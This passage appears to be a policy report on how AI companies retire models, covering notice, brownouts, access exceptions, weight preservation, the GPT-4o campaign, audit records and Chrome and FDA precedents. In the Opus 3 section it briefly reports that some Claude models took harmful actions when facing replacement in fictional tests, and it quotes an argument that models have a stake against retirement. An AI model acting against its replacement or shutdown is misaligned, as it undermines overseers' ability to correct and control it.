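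Owners of other breeds would catch the dog app's mistake quickly, but a rare critical use can stay broken for much longer. Suppose a pharmacy's program sends each prescription to a model and shows an alert if two drugs are dangerous together, which happens once in 500 prescriptions. After the model shuts down, the program treats the error as "no problem found". When a dangerous combination comes in, the pharmacist sees no alert, just as with the other 499 prescriptions.

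At 20 prescriptions a day, an alert would normally appear about every 25 days. The pharmacist would have to go 75 days without one before chance became an unlikely explanation, by the rule of three, and about three dangerous combinations would have gone through by then. Even an attentive pharmacist would have little reason to suspect anything before the first patient was at risk.

This is easy to fix. The program should display "could not check this prescription" whenever the model fails to answer. Sending a known dangerous drug pair every morning, as a canary case, would confirm that the alert still appears.

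The way a company replaces a model can also cause silent failure. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI automatically moved conversations and custom GPTs to newer models. That was convenient for most people, but the teacher whose class used a custom GPT would have seen no error prompting them to check its answers.

### Direct notice

An orderly retirement starts with closing the model to new customers, so that no one else comes to depend on it. Microsoft does this on its Azure cloud service twelve months after a model's launch and retires the model at eighteen months. In June, GitHub (2026) began retiring GitHub Models, a service that let developers use models from several companies, by closing it to new customers. Existing customers kept their access for the time being.

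The company then has to tell existing customers. The studies of ordinary software that Wu reviews recommend timely warnings that name an alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic email active customers, which can miss occasional users and finished research projects. Emailing every account that used the model in the past year would cost almost nothing more.

Emails can also reach the wrong person. Kim notes that they go to the account that created the API key, which may belong to a contractor who has since left. Several developers in the study learned of a retirement only from the error. Microsoft has dealt with this by also posting alerts that anyone with permission to view a customer's Azure resources can see. Anthropic advises customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves instead of relying on an email.

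If the woman with slurred speech uses a charity's app, the email goes to the charity. The company should ask developers to tell their users and to report any task that fails on the replacement. It should send the email from an address that accepts replies, so that a charity can write back if, for example, the new model changes doses, a problem that usage figures would not show.

In a chat product, the company can show people a notice when they open the old model, but whether they see it in time depends on how often they use it. Someone who needs the model on one unpredictable day a year has about a 4 percent chance of seeing a 15-day notice, 16 percent for 60 days and 50 percent for six months. Only a year-long notice would reach everyone with a yearly need. This is a better argument for a year's notice than the Assistants API example, because it doesn't depend on how developers behave.

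### Warnings inside the service

A company can also put the warning in its API's responses, where the program using the API will receive it. Every response carries *headers*, short lines of information that software can read and users don't see. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a standard header for signalling deprecation. An older header, described in the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 8594 on The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (2019), gives the date when a service is likely to stop responding.

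Kim recommends such headers because they reach the running system rather than somebody's inbox. OpenAI similarly lets developers' programs look up each model's shutdown date. The charity could check every day and alert its staff 90 days ahead. But someone has to write that program, and the people most likely to write it probably read the announcements anyway.

Warnings also help the company. After sending them for a month, it can list the accounts still making requests and contact those first. It can't tell from the requests whether the developers have seen the warning and ignored it. Kim cites earlier research in which Java developers largely ignored deprecation warnings, so a company would be unwise to rely on warnings alone.

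### Scheduled outages

A short outage is harder to ignore than an announcement. On 1 July 2026 GitHub announced that GitHub Models would close on 30 July, after brownouts, or short trial outages, on 16 and 23 July. A developer who had missed the announcement but noticed a brownout would have a week or two to fix the program.

Willison (2026) did not learn of the shutdown until 9 August, when an automated job failed. The service had been gone for ten days, but the error message still described it as "temporarily unavailable" because of a scheduled brownout, so a developer who believed the message would have waited for the service to come back.

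Both of GitHub's brownouts fell on a Thursday, so a program that ran only on Mondays would have missed them. More Thursday brownouts would not have helped. Companies should vary the day and hour of brownouts, and the error message should give the final shutdown date and link to instructions.

The company could switch the model off for a few minutes, then for a few hours, and watch which accounts stop sending requests and which write to support. To avoid cutting off people who need the model to speak, it could exempt accounts that have reported such uses and contact them individually.

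### The shutdown and the months after it

Developers can plan around a date only if they believe it. In March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Kim found that developers moved away from it at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. Kim suggests that a date that can move doesn't work as a deadline, though the commit counts aren't enough to confirm this. Firm dates didn't make developers move on time either. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before. A firm date therefore needs warnings and outages to go with it.

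A company should also avoid shutting a model down at the end of December or when a particular use peaks, such as during tax season or university exams. It should choose a day early in the working week, when its own staff and its customers' staff are there to respond.

After the shutdown, the company should keep counting requests for the old model. It may be the only party that can see a silent failure, because its servers record an error each time, even if the pharmacy's program displays "no problem found". An account that sends one failed request a month is worth phoning, since it could belong to a rare user that every earlier step missed.

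The company should monitor for at least three months after the shutdown, because only 9 percent of the late fixes in Kim's study came within a week, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months. It should also be able to restore the model quickly if it finds somebody in serious trouble. GitHub ended access for every customer on 30 July, including those still using the service.

### What longer notice costs

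Each extra month of notice means running the old model for another month. If the label reader in the earlier example costs $200,000 a month to run, extending its notice from two months to twelve adds $2 million. Spending part of that money on finding and helping the people who depend on the label reader might do them more good than ten more months of warnings they never see.

Kim argues that a company would lose few customers by giving longer notice, since only 8 percent of the moves were to a different provider. For the same reason, companies have little commercial incentive to give longer notice. Developers whose apps had broken were no more likely to leave than the others, so a company that gives 60 days' notice loses few of them.

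Announcing a retirement date earlier costs much less than running the model for longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for fourteen months, and Anthropic gave 61 days' notice of its retirement. If Anthropic had announced that date at launch, customers would have had fourteen months' notice and the model would have cost no more to run. Microsoft already sets a retirement date at launch. Anthropic publishes only the earliest possible date, usually a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date passed on 15 October 2026, so its users could now receive a 60-day notice at any time.

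A company that sets a shutdown date far in advance has to commit before it knows how popular or expensive the model will be, and developers may forget the date. Google published an earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash a year in advance, yet Kim estimates that 64 percent of moves away from Google's models came late. An early date is useful mainly as a first step, followed by reminders as it approaches.

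Long notice is hardest to defend when the old model is dangerous. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to act faster in such cases. If the plaintiffs are right that GPT-4o reinforced delusions, keeping it in ChatGPT for another six months could have hurt more people. But a company can move the dangerous conversations to a safer model at once, as OpenAI did with sensitive messages in September 2025, and still give full notice for the model's other uses.

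## Keeping access for those who still need it

A company can retire a model for most people and still keep it for those whose tasks fail on the replacement. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to some users after retiring it in January 2026, and campaigners want OpenAI to do something similar for GPT-4o. The options differ in whom they help and what they cost:

| Option | What it preserves | What it costs the company |
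|---|---|---|
| Continued API access | The model, for any developer who pays | Chips, engineers' time and security checks |
| Access on request | The model, for people who apply and are accepted | Nearly as many chips, plus staff to handle applications |
| Longer terms for some customers | The model, for a chosen group until a later date | The same chips for a limited time |
| Stored weights | The possibility of bringing the model back | Storage |
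| Released weights | A copy for anyone with enough computing power | Control over the model, and perhaps an advantage over rivals |
| Software handed to others | An app or feature, if somebody else maintains it | Legal and engineering work on the transfer |

### What an exception costs

Once a company has decided to keep a model running, it saves little by limiting who can use it, because the cost of keeping the model ready to answer hardly changes with the number of requests. The old label reader in the earlier example costs $200,000 a month to run. If its 500 monthly readings come from 50 blind people, the company is spending $4,000 a month on each of them. Letting in another 500 people who merely prefer the old model would add only the cost of answering their requests.

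The company saves much more by running the model for fewer hours. If it loads the label reader for one hour a day and uses the chips for other work the rest of the time, the cost falls to about $8,300 a month. This schedule would suit someone who sorts a week's medicines every Sunday, or a researcher rerunning an old experiment. It would not help a blind person who wakes in pain at night and has to tell two boxes apart, or the woman with slurred speech, who dictates throughout the day.

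Users could also pay to keep access. In #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), campaigners asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or to sell a "Legacy Tier", an add-on with a daily token limit. The limit would keep a few heavy users from driving up costs. If 20,000 subscribers each paid $10 a month, the tier would bring in $200,000 a month. GPT-4o might well have attracted that many, since at least about 129,000 people probably chose it on an average day in January. OpenAI has not published what the model costs to run, so outsiders can't tell whether the tier would cover its costs.

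A fee works badly for rare critical uses because so few people share the cost. The 50 blind people would each have to pay $4,000 a month. The dedicated capacity that OpenAI may sell to some developers after a shutdown has the same problem, since one customer presumably has to pay the whole fixed cost.

### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full process the company had promised in November 2025. Every paying subscriber to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, could keep using the model, and developers could apply for access through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company said it intended to grant access "liberally" and encouraged anyone who would find the model valuable to apply. It gave no criteria, response time or end date.

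Anthropic chose Opus 3 for the exception because of its character, which it described as honest, emotionally sensitive and "prone to philosophical monologues". It also wrote that many users loved the model and that researchers found it unusually interesting to study. Anthropic published no usage figures for Opus 3 and did not cite usage as a reason for the exception.

These reasons favour a model with admirers. Suppose a speech charity had built its app on Claude Haiku 3, a smaller model that Anthropic retired in April 2026. The app's users might have had far more to lose than people who enjoyed Opus 3's monologues, but they would probably have been too few to make Haiku 3 "beloved". The Opus 3 announcement does not mention any search for uses like this.

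Anthropic also had motives unrelated to users. It is unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally, so it interviews each one before retirement and records the answers. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its writing, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. The company also hopes that gentler retirements will make models safer, because some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement in tests using fictional scenarios.

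Critics attack this reasoning from both sides. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* objects that newsletters and talk of a model's preferences encourage vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs, argues that Anthropic and its rivals do too little, and that retiring models against their apparent wishes will make future ones harder to align. A company that accepted Starlight's argument would keep the models that objected most to retirement when interviewed, which may not be the ones people depend on.

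Anthropic did not promise to treat other models the same way. It retired seven more on its API between February and November 2026, and its deprecations page does not mention continued access to any of them. But the page does not mention the Opus 3 exception either. It lists Opus 3 only as retired, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the recommended replacement.

### Stored weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It could then make old models available again, and has said it is exploring this for selected models as costs fall. It has not promised anyone access or set a date.

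Stored weights cannot answer requests, so the promise would not help the woman with slurred speech on the day after a shutdown. She would still need another way to talk to her pharmacist. If the model came back five years later, it might mostly help other people.

Stored weights may also become harder to use as the software and chips that ran them disappear. The weights alone may not bring back the service people remember, because its behaviour also depended on instructions, filters and settings. A company that wants to be able to restore a service should store those too, along with test cases and a large set of the old model's answers. The answers are also useful by themselves. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's developer forum was looking for archived outputs from a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the post had no replies a month later.

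Storage is cheap enough that a company has little reason to delete a model. Grok-1, whose weights xAI released in 2024, has 314 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 628 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive, though protecting the drive from theft probably costs more than buying it.

In the forum thread *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it would keep GPT-4o's weights or delete them. The developer accepted that the model had to be retired and wrote, "I am not asking for access. I am asking for disclosure." Answering would take OpenAI almost no effort or money, and a promise to keep the weights would take little more.

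### GPT-4o in the API

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API. However, chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that ChatGPT users knew, was due to leave the API a few days later. VentureBeat had reported that OpenAI considered this version a legacy system with relatively low API usage.

That left three dated snapshots from May, August and November 2024. OpenAI shut down the May snapshot on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters, and OpenAI's deprecations page lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the other two. Some form of GPT-4o therefore remained available through the API for eleven months after it left ChatGPT.

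Those months helped some people much more than others. A developer could carry on as before. Someone who had only used the ChatGPT app needed to find another company's app or build one, pay by the token, and recreate the instructions and memories ChatGPT had stored. People too ill to type would have struggled to do this without help.

The January shutdown will also end *fine-tuned* versions of GPT-4o, which customers have trained further on their own examples. If the speech charity had fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of unclear sentences, each paired with what the speaker meant, it would lose that version too. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but Digital Matters warns that customers can't repeat the training on any newer OpenAI model. Luna costs less per token than GPT-4o, but the charity would care much more about whether Luna could understand its users without the extra training.

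### The proposal to release GPT-4o's weights

On 7 October 2026 a campaigner who posts on X as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archiving policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the campaign, describes the proposal. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools, comparing this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. Under the proposal, OpenAI would no longer have to run the model for anyone. A week later, OpenAI announced the January shutdown.

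Campaigners had made similar requests before. In February a petition called *Save GPT-4o* asked for the weights under a non-commercial research licence and disputed OpenAI's 0.1 percent usage figure. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. Failing that, it wanted OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October, according to 量子位.

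By then the February petition had only 472 signatures, while an older one asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930. The older petition had far more publicity and ten more months to collect signatures. Still, the gap suggests that most supporters wanted to keep using the model in the app, and few of them could have run it at home.

The fullest accessibility case is Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition with 1,966 signatures. Damore argues that GPT-4o worked as assistive technology, especially for neurodivergent people, and that removing it without an equivalent may be disability discrimination under US law. Most of the testimonies concern anxiety, grief or depression. One comes from a volunteer who teaches teenagers unable to speak and used GPT-4o as an "interpreter" for them. This resembles the invented case of the woman with slurred speech, but the petition does not explain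 what the model did for the students or whether the teacher tried a newer one.

Released weights would help such a teacher only if somebody ran the model. Damore estimates that GPT-4o has between 200 and 500 billion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed its size. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 400 to 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Engineers can compress a model to about a quarter of that size, but this can change its answers, and the result would still be too large for a normal laptop. A charity or company would have to rent the chips and pay the ongoing cost that OpenAI no longer wanted to pay, though it could share that cost with other groups that needed the model.

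#### Safety

A company cannot withdraw weights once people have copied them. OpenAI's leaders made this point about a different model in July 2025, when they delayed the company's first open-weight release in years. Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, and Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder (2025).

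The objection is especially serious for GPT-4o because of the harms alleged in the lawsuits. While OpenAI ran the model, it could send sensitive messages to a safer one, add protections for teenagers or shut the model off. It could do none of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. Anyone running a copy could also remove whatever caution the model had learned in training.

The July coalition replied that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. This is accurate, but OpenAI also rated a fourth category, persuasion, as borderline medium in the model's 2024 system card, a report on its safety tests. That category seems the most relevant to a model accused of reinforcing delusions. The system card also came out seven months before the version the coalition wants, so its ratings may not apply to that version.

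*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, so the company is willing to release some models even though it cannot recall them. But it delayed that launch for extra safety tests on models it had always meant to publish. It would presumably want to test GPT-4o at least as thoroughly before releasing its weights, and that work would take staff away from newer models.

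#### Commercial interests

BlueBeba accused OpenAI of retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating its weights as too valuable ever to release. The two positions are compatible, because a competitor could still learn something useful from a model that is too expensive to keep running for its few remaining users. In February, OpenAI was still running ChatGPT's voice and image functions on models closely related to GPT-4o, so releasing the weights might have exposed technology it was still selling. That concern has probably weakened since, as OpenAI has introduced newer voice and image models.

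OpenAI also makes its money by selling access to models that customers cannot download. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, discussed a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which 25 US companies and organisations had signed but OpenAI and Anthropic had not. 吕 argued that both were protecting the closed models on which their planned stock market listings depended, at valuations approaching $1 trillion. OpenAI later signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, but signing a letter against restrictions on open models does not commit a company to releasing its own.

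Giving a model away can also benefit its developer commercially. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, made public in a court case and quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. GPT-4o is now so old that rivals would gain little from it that they could not get from newer open-weight models, so the commercial case against releasing it looks weaker than the safety case.

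OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-4o's weights seems reasonable while courts are still considering whether the model contributed to people's deaths. But that doesn't rule out promising to store the weights, or letting a university or disability organisation use the model on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI would keep control either way, and supervised access would help the people with the strongest claim to continued access much sooner than a download would.

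### Handing over an app

Sometimes people depend on an app or feature more than on the model behind it. The company could give the label reader's code to a charity for blind people, with permission to change it. The charity could then choose another model, adapt the app to new phones and keep the buttons and spoken instructions that users know.

The transfer works only if the charity gets everything the app needs. If the code sends each photograph to a model that the company has shut down, the app won't work. The charity would have to find a substitute model and test it on real labels before anyone relied on it. A small model that runs on the phone avoids this problem, because nobody has to pay to keep a server running.

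The company should also pay for the first year or two of maintenance. A charity that accepts free software takes on security fixes, complaints and updates for every new version of the phone's operating system. If the charity cannot afford an engineer, the app may stop working later without warning.

### Who qualifies for an exception?

The simplest rule is to let existing customers keep access, as Microsoft does on Azure between closing a model to new customers and retiring it. This requires no application forms or questions about disability. But it excludes new customers who come to need the old model later, for example after a stroke.

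Rules based on recent use can also shut out organisations that rarely need a model. OpenAI is phasing out the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. From 2 July 2026 it barred organisations from starting new training jobs if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. An organisation that needs its model on one unpredictable day a year would have had about a 16 percent chance of using it in that period, so it would probably have lost the right to train a new version.

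Payment is a third common test, and Anthropic used it for Opus 3 on claude.ai. It leaves out people who cannot afford a subscription, and some of them may have lost their income to the illness that makes them need the model.

An application process lets a company consider each person's need, but only for people who apply. Suppose 1,000 people need an exception, 40 percent of them hear about it, half of those apply and the company accepts 90 percent. Only 180 people get access. The company may be satisfied with its acceptance rate, and when it later counts the people using the exception, it will find 180 and may conclude that hardly anyone needed it.

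An exception can also come too late. In December 2025 a business that used Opus 3 through Cursor, a coding tool, wrote in the forum thread *The Model claude-3-opus does not work with your current plan* that the model had helped "in all our ongoing tasks". A Cursor employee recommended Claude Opus 4.5 as cheaper and more capable. The customer agreed to look at other models because Opus 3 had only three weeks left. Anthropic announced its exception after that deadline. The newer model may have suited this customer well, but customers it suited less well would have given up Opus 3 for the same reason.

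A company should announce an exception for people who still need access in the same message as the retirement. It should repeat the exception on the deprecations page and in the error that programs receive after the shutdown, since some people will learn about the retirement only from that error. It should let a carer, a speech therapist or a charity apply on someone else's behalf, and accept applications by phone. For people it has already identified as dependent on the retired system, it should continue access automatically and let them opt out.

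Because extra users cost little once the model is running, the company can usually accept a short description of the task and one example of the replacement failing as evidence of need. Asking for medical records would deter people with a real need and save hardly any money. If the company refuses someone, a person outside the team that wants to retire the model should hear the appeal, perhaps with advice from a disability organisation.

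Granting access generously is a bad idea when the old model is dangerous, because each additional user adds to the risk. The company can instead limit the exception to a task, as OpenAI did by keeping Advanced voice only for live video and screen sharing. The speech app could keep using the old model to make unclear sentences clear, so the woman could still reach the pharmacist. The company could block long personal conversations with the model, and would not have to offer it as a companion to anybody.

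## Auditing a retirement decision

An auditor has to establish what a company knew when it decided to retire a model, which rare uses it looked for, how it weighed the stakes, what it tested, and what happened to people afterwards. Outsiders see only an announcement and then a shutdown, so they would struggle to tell whether the company searched for people who depend on a little-used model, tested the replacement with them and arranged exceptions, or just picked a date.

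The outcome of a retirement is a poor guide to how well the company made the decision. A company that never looked for people who relied on what it retired may harm nobody by luck. Even a careful search may miss one person because a charity never answered the company's emails. The auditor therefore needs documents that the company wrote and dated before the shutdown, since after a scandal staff tend to remember knowing much more or much less than they did.

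### A decision record

The ten-field record below is this report's own synthesis, not an existing standard. A company would complete the first nine fields before announcing a retirement and the tenth over the following year.

| Field | Evidence an auditor would ask for | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is going | Product, exact model names, dates, and what will happen to requests | "Older models" |
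| 2. Reason and decision-maker | Costs, safety findings or capacity plans, and the name of someone who could have refused | Low usage is the only reason |
| 3. Usage | Whom the company counted, over what period, and how the figure moved when defaults or access changed | A single percentage |
| 4. Rare uses | The uses that staff searched for, the sample size and the search's error rate | "We saw no such use" |
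| 5. Dependents | Whom the company asked, how, and what they answered | Only complaints that arrived unprompted |
| 6. Stakes | Estimated harm from retiring the model and from keeping it, with a range for each | Every use counts the same |
| 7. Replacement | Both models' results on the same cases, separately for each critical use | A better average score |
| 8. Notice | Messages, dates, and the share of affected accounts that responded | A blog post |
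| 9. Exceptions | Who can keep access, for how long, and how many applicants the company refused | A form that few people know about |
| 10. Aftermath | Failed requests, follow-up interviews, and the finding that would bring the model back | "No complaints" |

In the case of the woman with slurred speech, a strong answer in field 4 might be that the company searched a million of the old model's messages for unclear speech, found 30 likely cases, and knows that its search misses about four in ten such cases. "No accessibility concerns identified" would be weak, since a company could write it without looking. Even "we did not search for medical uses" is better, because the auditor then knows what to ask for next.

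A company could fill in all ten fields without changing how it retires models. The auditor can guard against this by repeating the work behind two or three fields, for example by running fifty of the company's test cases on both models. This has to happen while the old model still runs. The auditor should also check whether the company began looking for people who depended on the model before it announced the retirement. If it began only afterwards, the search may have helped people, but it can't have influenced the decision.

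The full record would be excessive for retiring a font. A company could fill in the first five fields for everything it withdraws, and the rest only if it finds a use whose failure could seriously hurt somebody.

### How Chrome removes web features

Google already reviews the removal of web features from its Chrome browser in public. Engineers who want to remove a feature post a proposal to an open mailing list, and any significant change that would break websites needs approval from three designated reviewers (Byers, 2017, *Blink principles of web compatibility*). Between April 2013 and March 2017, the project considered more than 200 such proposals, about one a week, and still approved some version of 85 percent.

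The reviewers start from a published usage share, which Chromium's *UseCounter Wiki* defines as the number of page visits that use a feature divided by all page visits. By the project's rule of thumb, 0.1 percent is large, 0.001 percent is small but not trivial, and anything below about 0.00001 percent is generally trivial.

Byers also lists past removals and what went wrong with them, which companies rarely publish. Four of them show how poorly usage predicts damage:

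| Feature | Share of page visits | Result of removing or restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and other content embedded in a page's graphics code | Over 0.01% | Mostly missing icons |
| A dialog box that pauses the page until the user answers | Under 0.006% | A lot of trouble, particularly for businesses |
| Page content loaded through FTP, an old file-transfer system | 0.0003% | No reported complaints |
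| Pages inside a frame that load from the browser's own file storage | 0.0000008% | Severe failures for customers who run kiosks |

The kiosk feature's usage was about a twelfth of the level that Chrome's reviewers generally call trivial. By the figure Byers uses, Chrome users viewed 771 billion pages a month, so the feature would have appeared in about 6,200 of them. Google thought removing the feature was so safe that it skipped the usual warning period, but it then had to restore the feature for the apps those customers used.

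A kiosk might load one page in the morning and serve people from it all day, so page visits would understate its importance even if Google counted every visit. Byers warns that the count leaves out computers with usage reporting turned off, including many in businesses, and users in China, where Google's metrics servers are blocked.

Partly for this reason, Chrome often offers a temporary opt-out, which Byers calls "an act of humility and respect for developers". Somebody has to turn the opt-out on, so it also helps Google find out who still depends on a feature. When Google removed a feature for creating security keys, it decided when to delete the code based on how many organisations were still opting out.

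### The removal of XSLT

On 17 November 2026 Chrome stopped supporting XSLT, a language from 1999 that turns a file of data into a readable web page. Mason Freed, a Google engineer, had raised the idea on a public web standards forum on 1 August 2025, according to *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025). Freed (2025) formally proposed the removal on 24 October in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, mainly on security grounds. Chrome ran XSLT through ageing software that attackers had recently exploited and that nobody had maintained for about six months of 2025.

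Freed acknowledged that usage was too high for an ordinary removal. The more common way of using XSLT appeared in about 0.05 percent of page loads on average, fifty times the usual limit of 0.001 percent. Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* puts all use of XSLT at about 0.02 percent, still twenty times the limit. Freed argued that the danger to every Chrome user outweighed the harm to the few who needed the feature. Because the limit was public, anyone could see that Google was making an exception and judge the reason. When OpenAI cites "limited usage", nobody outside the company knows how much usage would have been enough.

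Freed also examined about 220 websites that used XSLT. About three-quarters were not visibly broken without it. Of the rest, 82 percent worked again after Freed added a one-line script that supplies the missing feature. The script couldn't repair the remaining ten sites, about 4.5 percent of the total. The survey measured whether pages looked right, which is a fair test for a list of links but a weaker one for a form that users have to submit.

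Several uses of XSLT came to light during the debate. Willison (2025) noticed that congress.gov used it to display bills. Other people used it to make news feeds readable. Chrome for Developers also mentions devices whose software nobody can update, which are the most worrying case because their makers can't add the one-line script. Their owners can install a browser extension that does the same job, if they find out about it. None of these examples is clearly a rare critical use, but a device in a hospital could be one, and Google's counters would not show where it was.

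The reviewers asked for more evidence before the removal went ahead. They wanted Google to disable XSLT in test versions of Chrome as soon as possible to find failures the survey had missed, and to report back after three months. Freed noted in the proposal that most developers who commented publicly opposed the removal. One of them asked why Google couldn't build the script into Chrome if it was so simple. A reviewer replied that this would be much harder to build and maintain than it seemed. That may be right, but it left thousands of website owners to each do a small job that Google did not want to do once for everyone. Moderators eventually locked the thread on the standards forum after personal attacks.

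Google kept to the proposed removal date, which gave website owners almost thirteen months' notice. Owners who need longer can register to keep XSLT working until 17 August 2027, and businesses can keep it enabled on the computers they manage.

The visible damage so far seems slight. On 23 November, Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) reported that nine of the 36 sitemaps it checked now appeared in Chrome as raw code. Sitemaps list a website's pages for search engines, which still read the files as before, and Taylor (2026), in *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken*, advised site owners against unnecessary fixes. The Newswire article was written by AI and covers only well-known organisations in one country, so it doesn't show whether old devices are affected.

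Even with thirteen months' notice, some large software projects finished late. Yoast, which makes a plugin for the website software WordPress, removed XSLT from its sitemaps the day after Chrome dropped it. WordPress itself scheduled the change for 8 December, three weeks late, after its developers discussed what should replace the readable version.

### Notice before critical drugs disappear

US drug law handles rare needs differently, basing the duty to give notice on how serious a drug's use is. The maker of a prescription drug must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before discontinuing it if the drug supports or sustains life, or prevents or treats a debilitating disease. In draft guidance, FDA (2024) says the duty generally applies "regardless of market share" and of how many other companies make an equivalent. An exception is blood for transfusion, for which only large suppliers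 have to give notice.

According to FDA (2011), only the sole maker of such a drug used to have to give notice. That rule resembles an AI company deciding that a retirement is harmless because rivals sell similar models. Now each drug maker has to report its own withdrawal, and the FDA judges how it affects patients.

Drug makers must tell the FDA that they are stopping production, and why, six months ahead where possible and no later than five business days after production stops. The FDA also recommends that they include the drug's market share, monthly sales and how long existing stock will last. If a company fails to notify the FDA, the agency sends it a letter, gives it 30 days to reply, and normally publishes the letter and any reply within 45 days.

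Drug makers required to give six months' notice before discontinuing a drug can still stop making it. US drug discontinuations rose from 106 in 2024 to 170 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*, and the most common reason for stopping was poor market conditions, especially low profits. The notice gives the FDA and hospitals time to look for another supplier, but this doesn't help if no other company wants to make the drug.

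### What carries over to AI models

An AI company could copy much of Chrome's process with little effort. It could define its usage share, publish the level below which it considers retirement, and keep a public list of withdrawals that hurt people. It could also add a button to the chat product labelled "keep this model for three more months" and ask users who click it why. Their answers would reveal needs that a usage share can't, but would still leave out people who never saw the button.

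Other parts of the process depend on features of the web that AI lacks. Freed could open 220 websites and look at them, but an auditor cannot do that with private conversations. XSLT follows written rules, so a short script can imitate it closely, but nobody can write a script that reproduces how a particular model interprets slurred speech. When a website opts out, the old feature runs on its visitors' computers, whereas each month of access to an old model uses the company's chips.

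The most useful idea from drug law is that a small market share doesn't excuse a company from giving notice. But the maker of insulin knows what it is for, whereas a general chatbot has no list of approved uses. A law that required notice only for *known* critical uses would therefore give AI companies a reason not to look for them. An equivalent rule for AI would have to require companies to search for critical uses and report what they find.

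Drugs also disappear more slowly than hosted models. After a factory closes, pharmacies may have months of stock, and a doctor or pharmacist can explain what to take instead. A hosted model stops for everybody on the same day, and the woman with slurred speech would have to find a substitute without help.

### Legal duties

The drug rules do not cover a chatbot, even if somebody's health depends on it. The FDA's guidance mentions a separate duty for makers of certain medical devices to report discontinuing them. A company that sells an AI product as a medical device should check whether that duty applies. The notice periods that OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers come from their own policies.

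An auditor in the European Union would need legal advice on consumer law, accessibility law and the AI Act. Consumer rules on changes to digital services might affect what notice subscribers get and whether they can cancel. Accessibility law may not cover the product, and if it does, it may protect a particular feature or only require the service as a whole to be accessible. The auditor would also ask whether any duty under the AI Act to document or assess risks applies to withdrawing a model as well as releasing one. The answers could differ between ChatGPT and a charity's app that uses the same model, because different organisations provide the two services.

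A retirement could comply with the law and still be a bad decision. For example, a company could give the notice that a contract requires but replace the woman's model with one that changes doses.

### The retirement of GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT

Public evidence fills only part of the record for OpenAI's planned removal of GPT-5.6 from ordinary chat in ChatGPT. An auditor would have to ask OpenAI about the entries marked "unknown" in the table.

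| Field | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. What is going | GPT-5.6 in ordinary chat, with 23 December as the target date |
| 2. Reason and decision-maker | Unknown |
| 3. Usage | Unknown |
| 4. Rare uses | Unknown |
| 5. Dependents | Some users have objected; whether OpenAI asked others is unknown |
| 6. Stakes | Unknown |
| 7. Replacement | GPT-6.2; results for critical uses unknown |
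| 8. Notice | At least 29 days |
| 9. Exceptions | Some; whether they cover critical uses is unknown |
| 10. Aftermath | Not due yet |

OpenAI may have taken all of these steps internally. But a person who relies on GPT-5.6 can't tell, and has to decide within weeks whether to look for an alternative.

The notice period is counted from 24 November, when Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI had confirmed the date. Most people who need the model only once a year would miss such short notice, and the target date is two days before Christmas.

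Blake described GPT-5.6 as popular and reported that fans considered GPT-6.2 inferior, but users of ordinary chat have had little time to compare them. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 on 17 November only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for professional tasks and programming, and wrote that "Regular Chat keeps its existing model choices". A week later, GPT-6.2 was rolling out as the replacement for GPT-5.6, so most people will have had less than five weeks to compare the two in chat.

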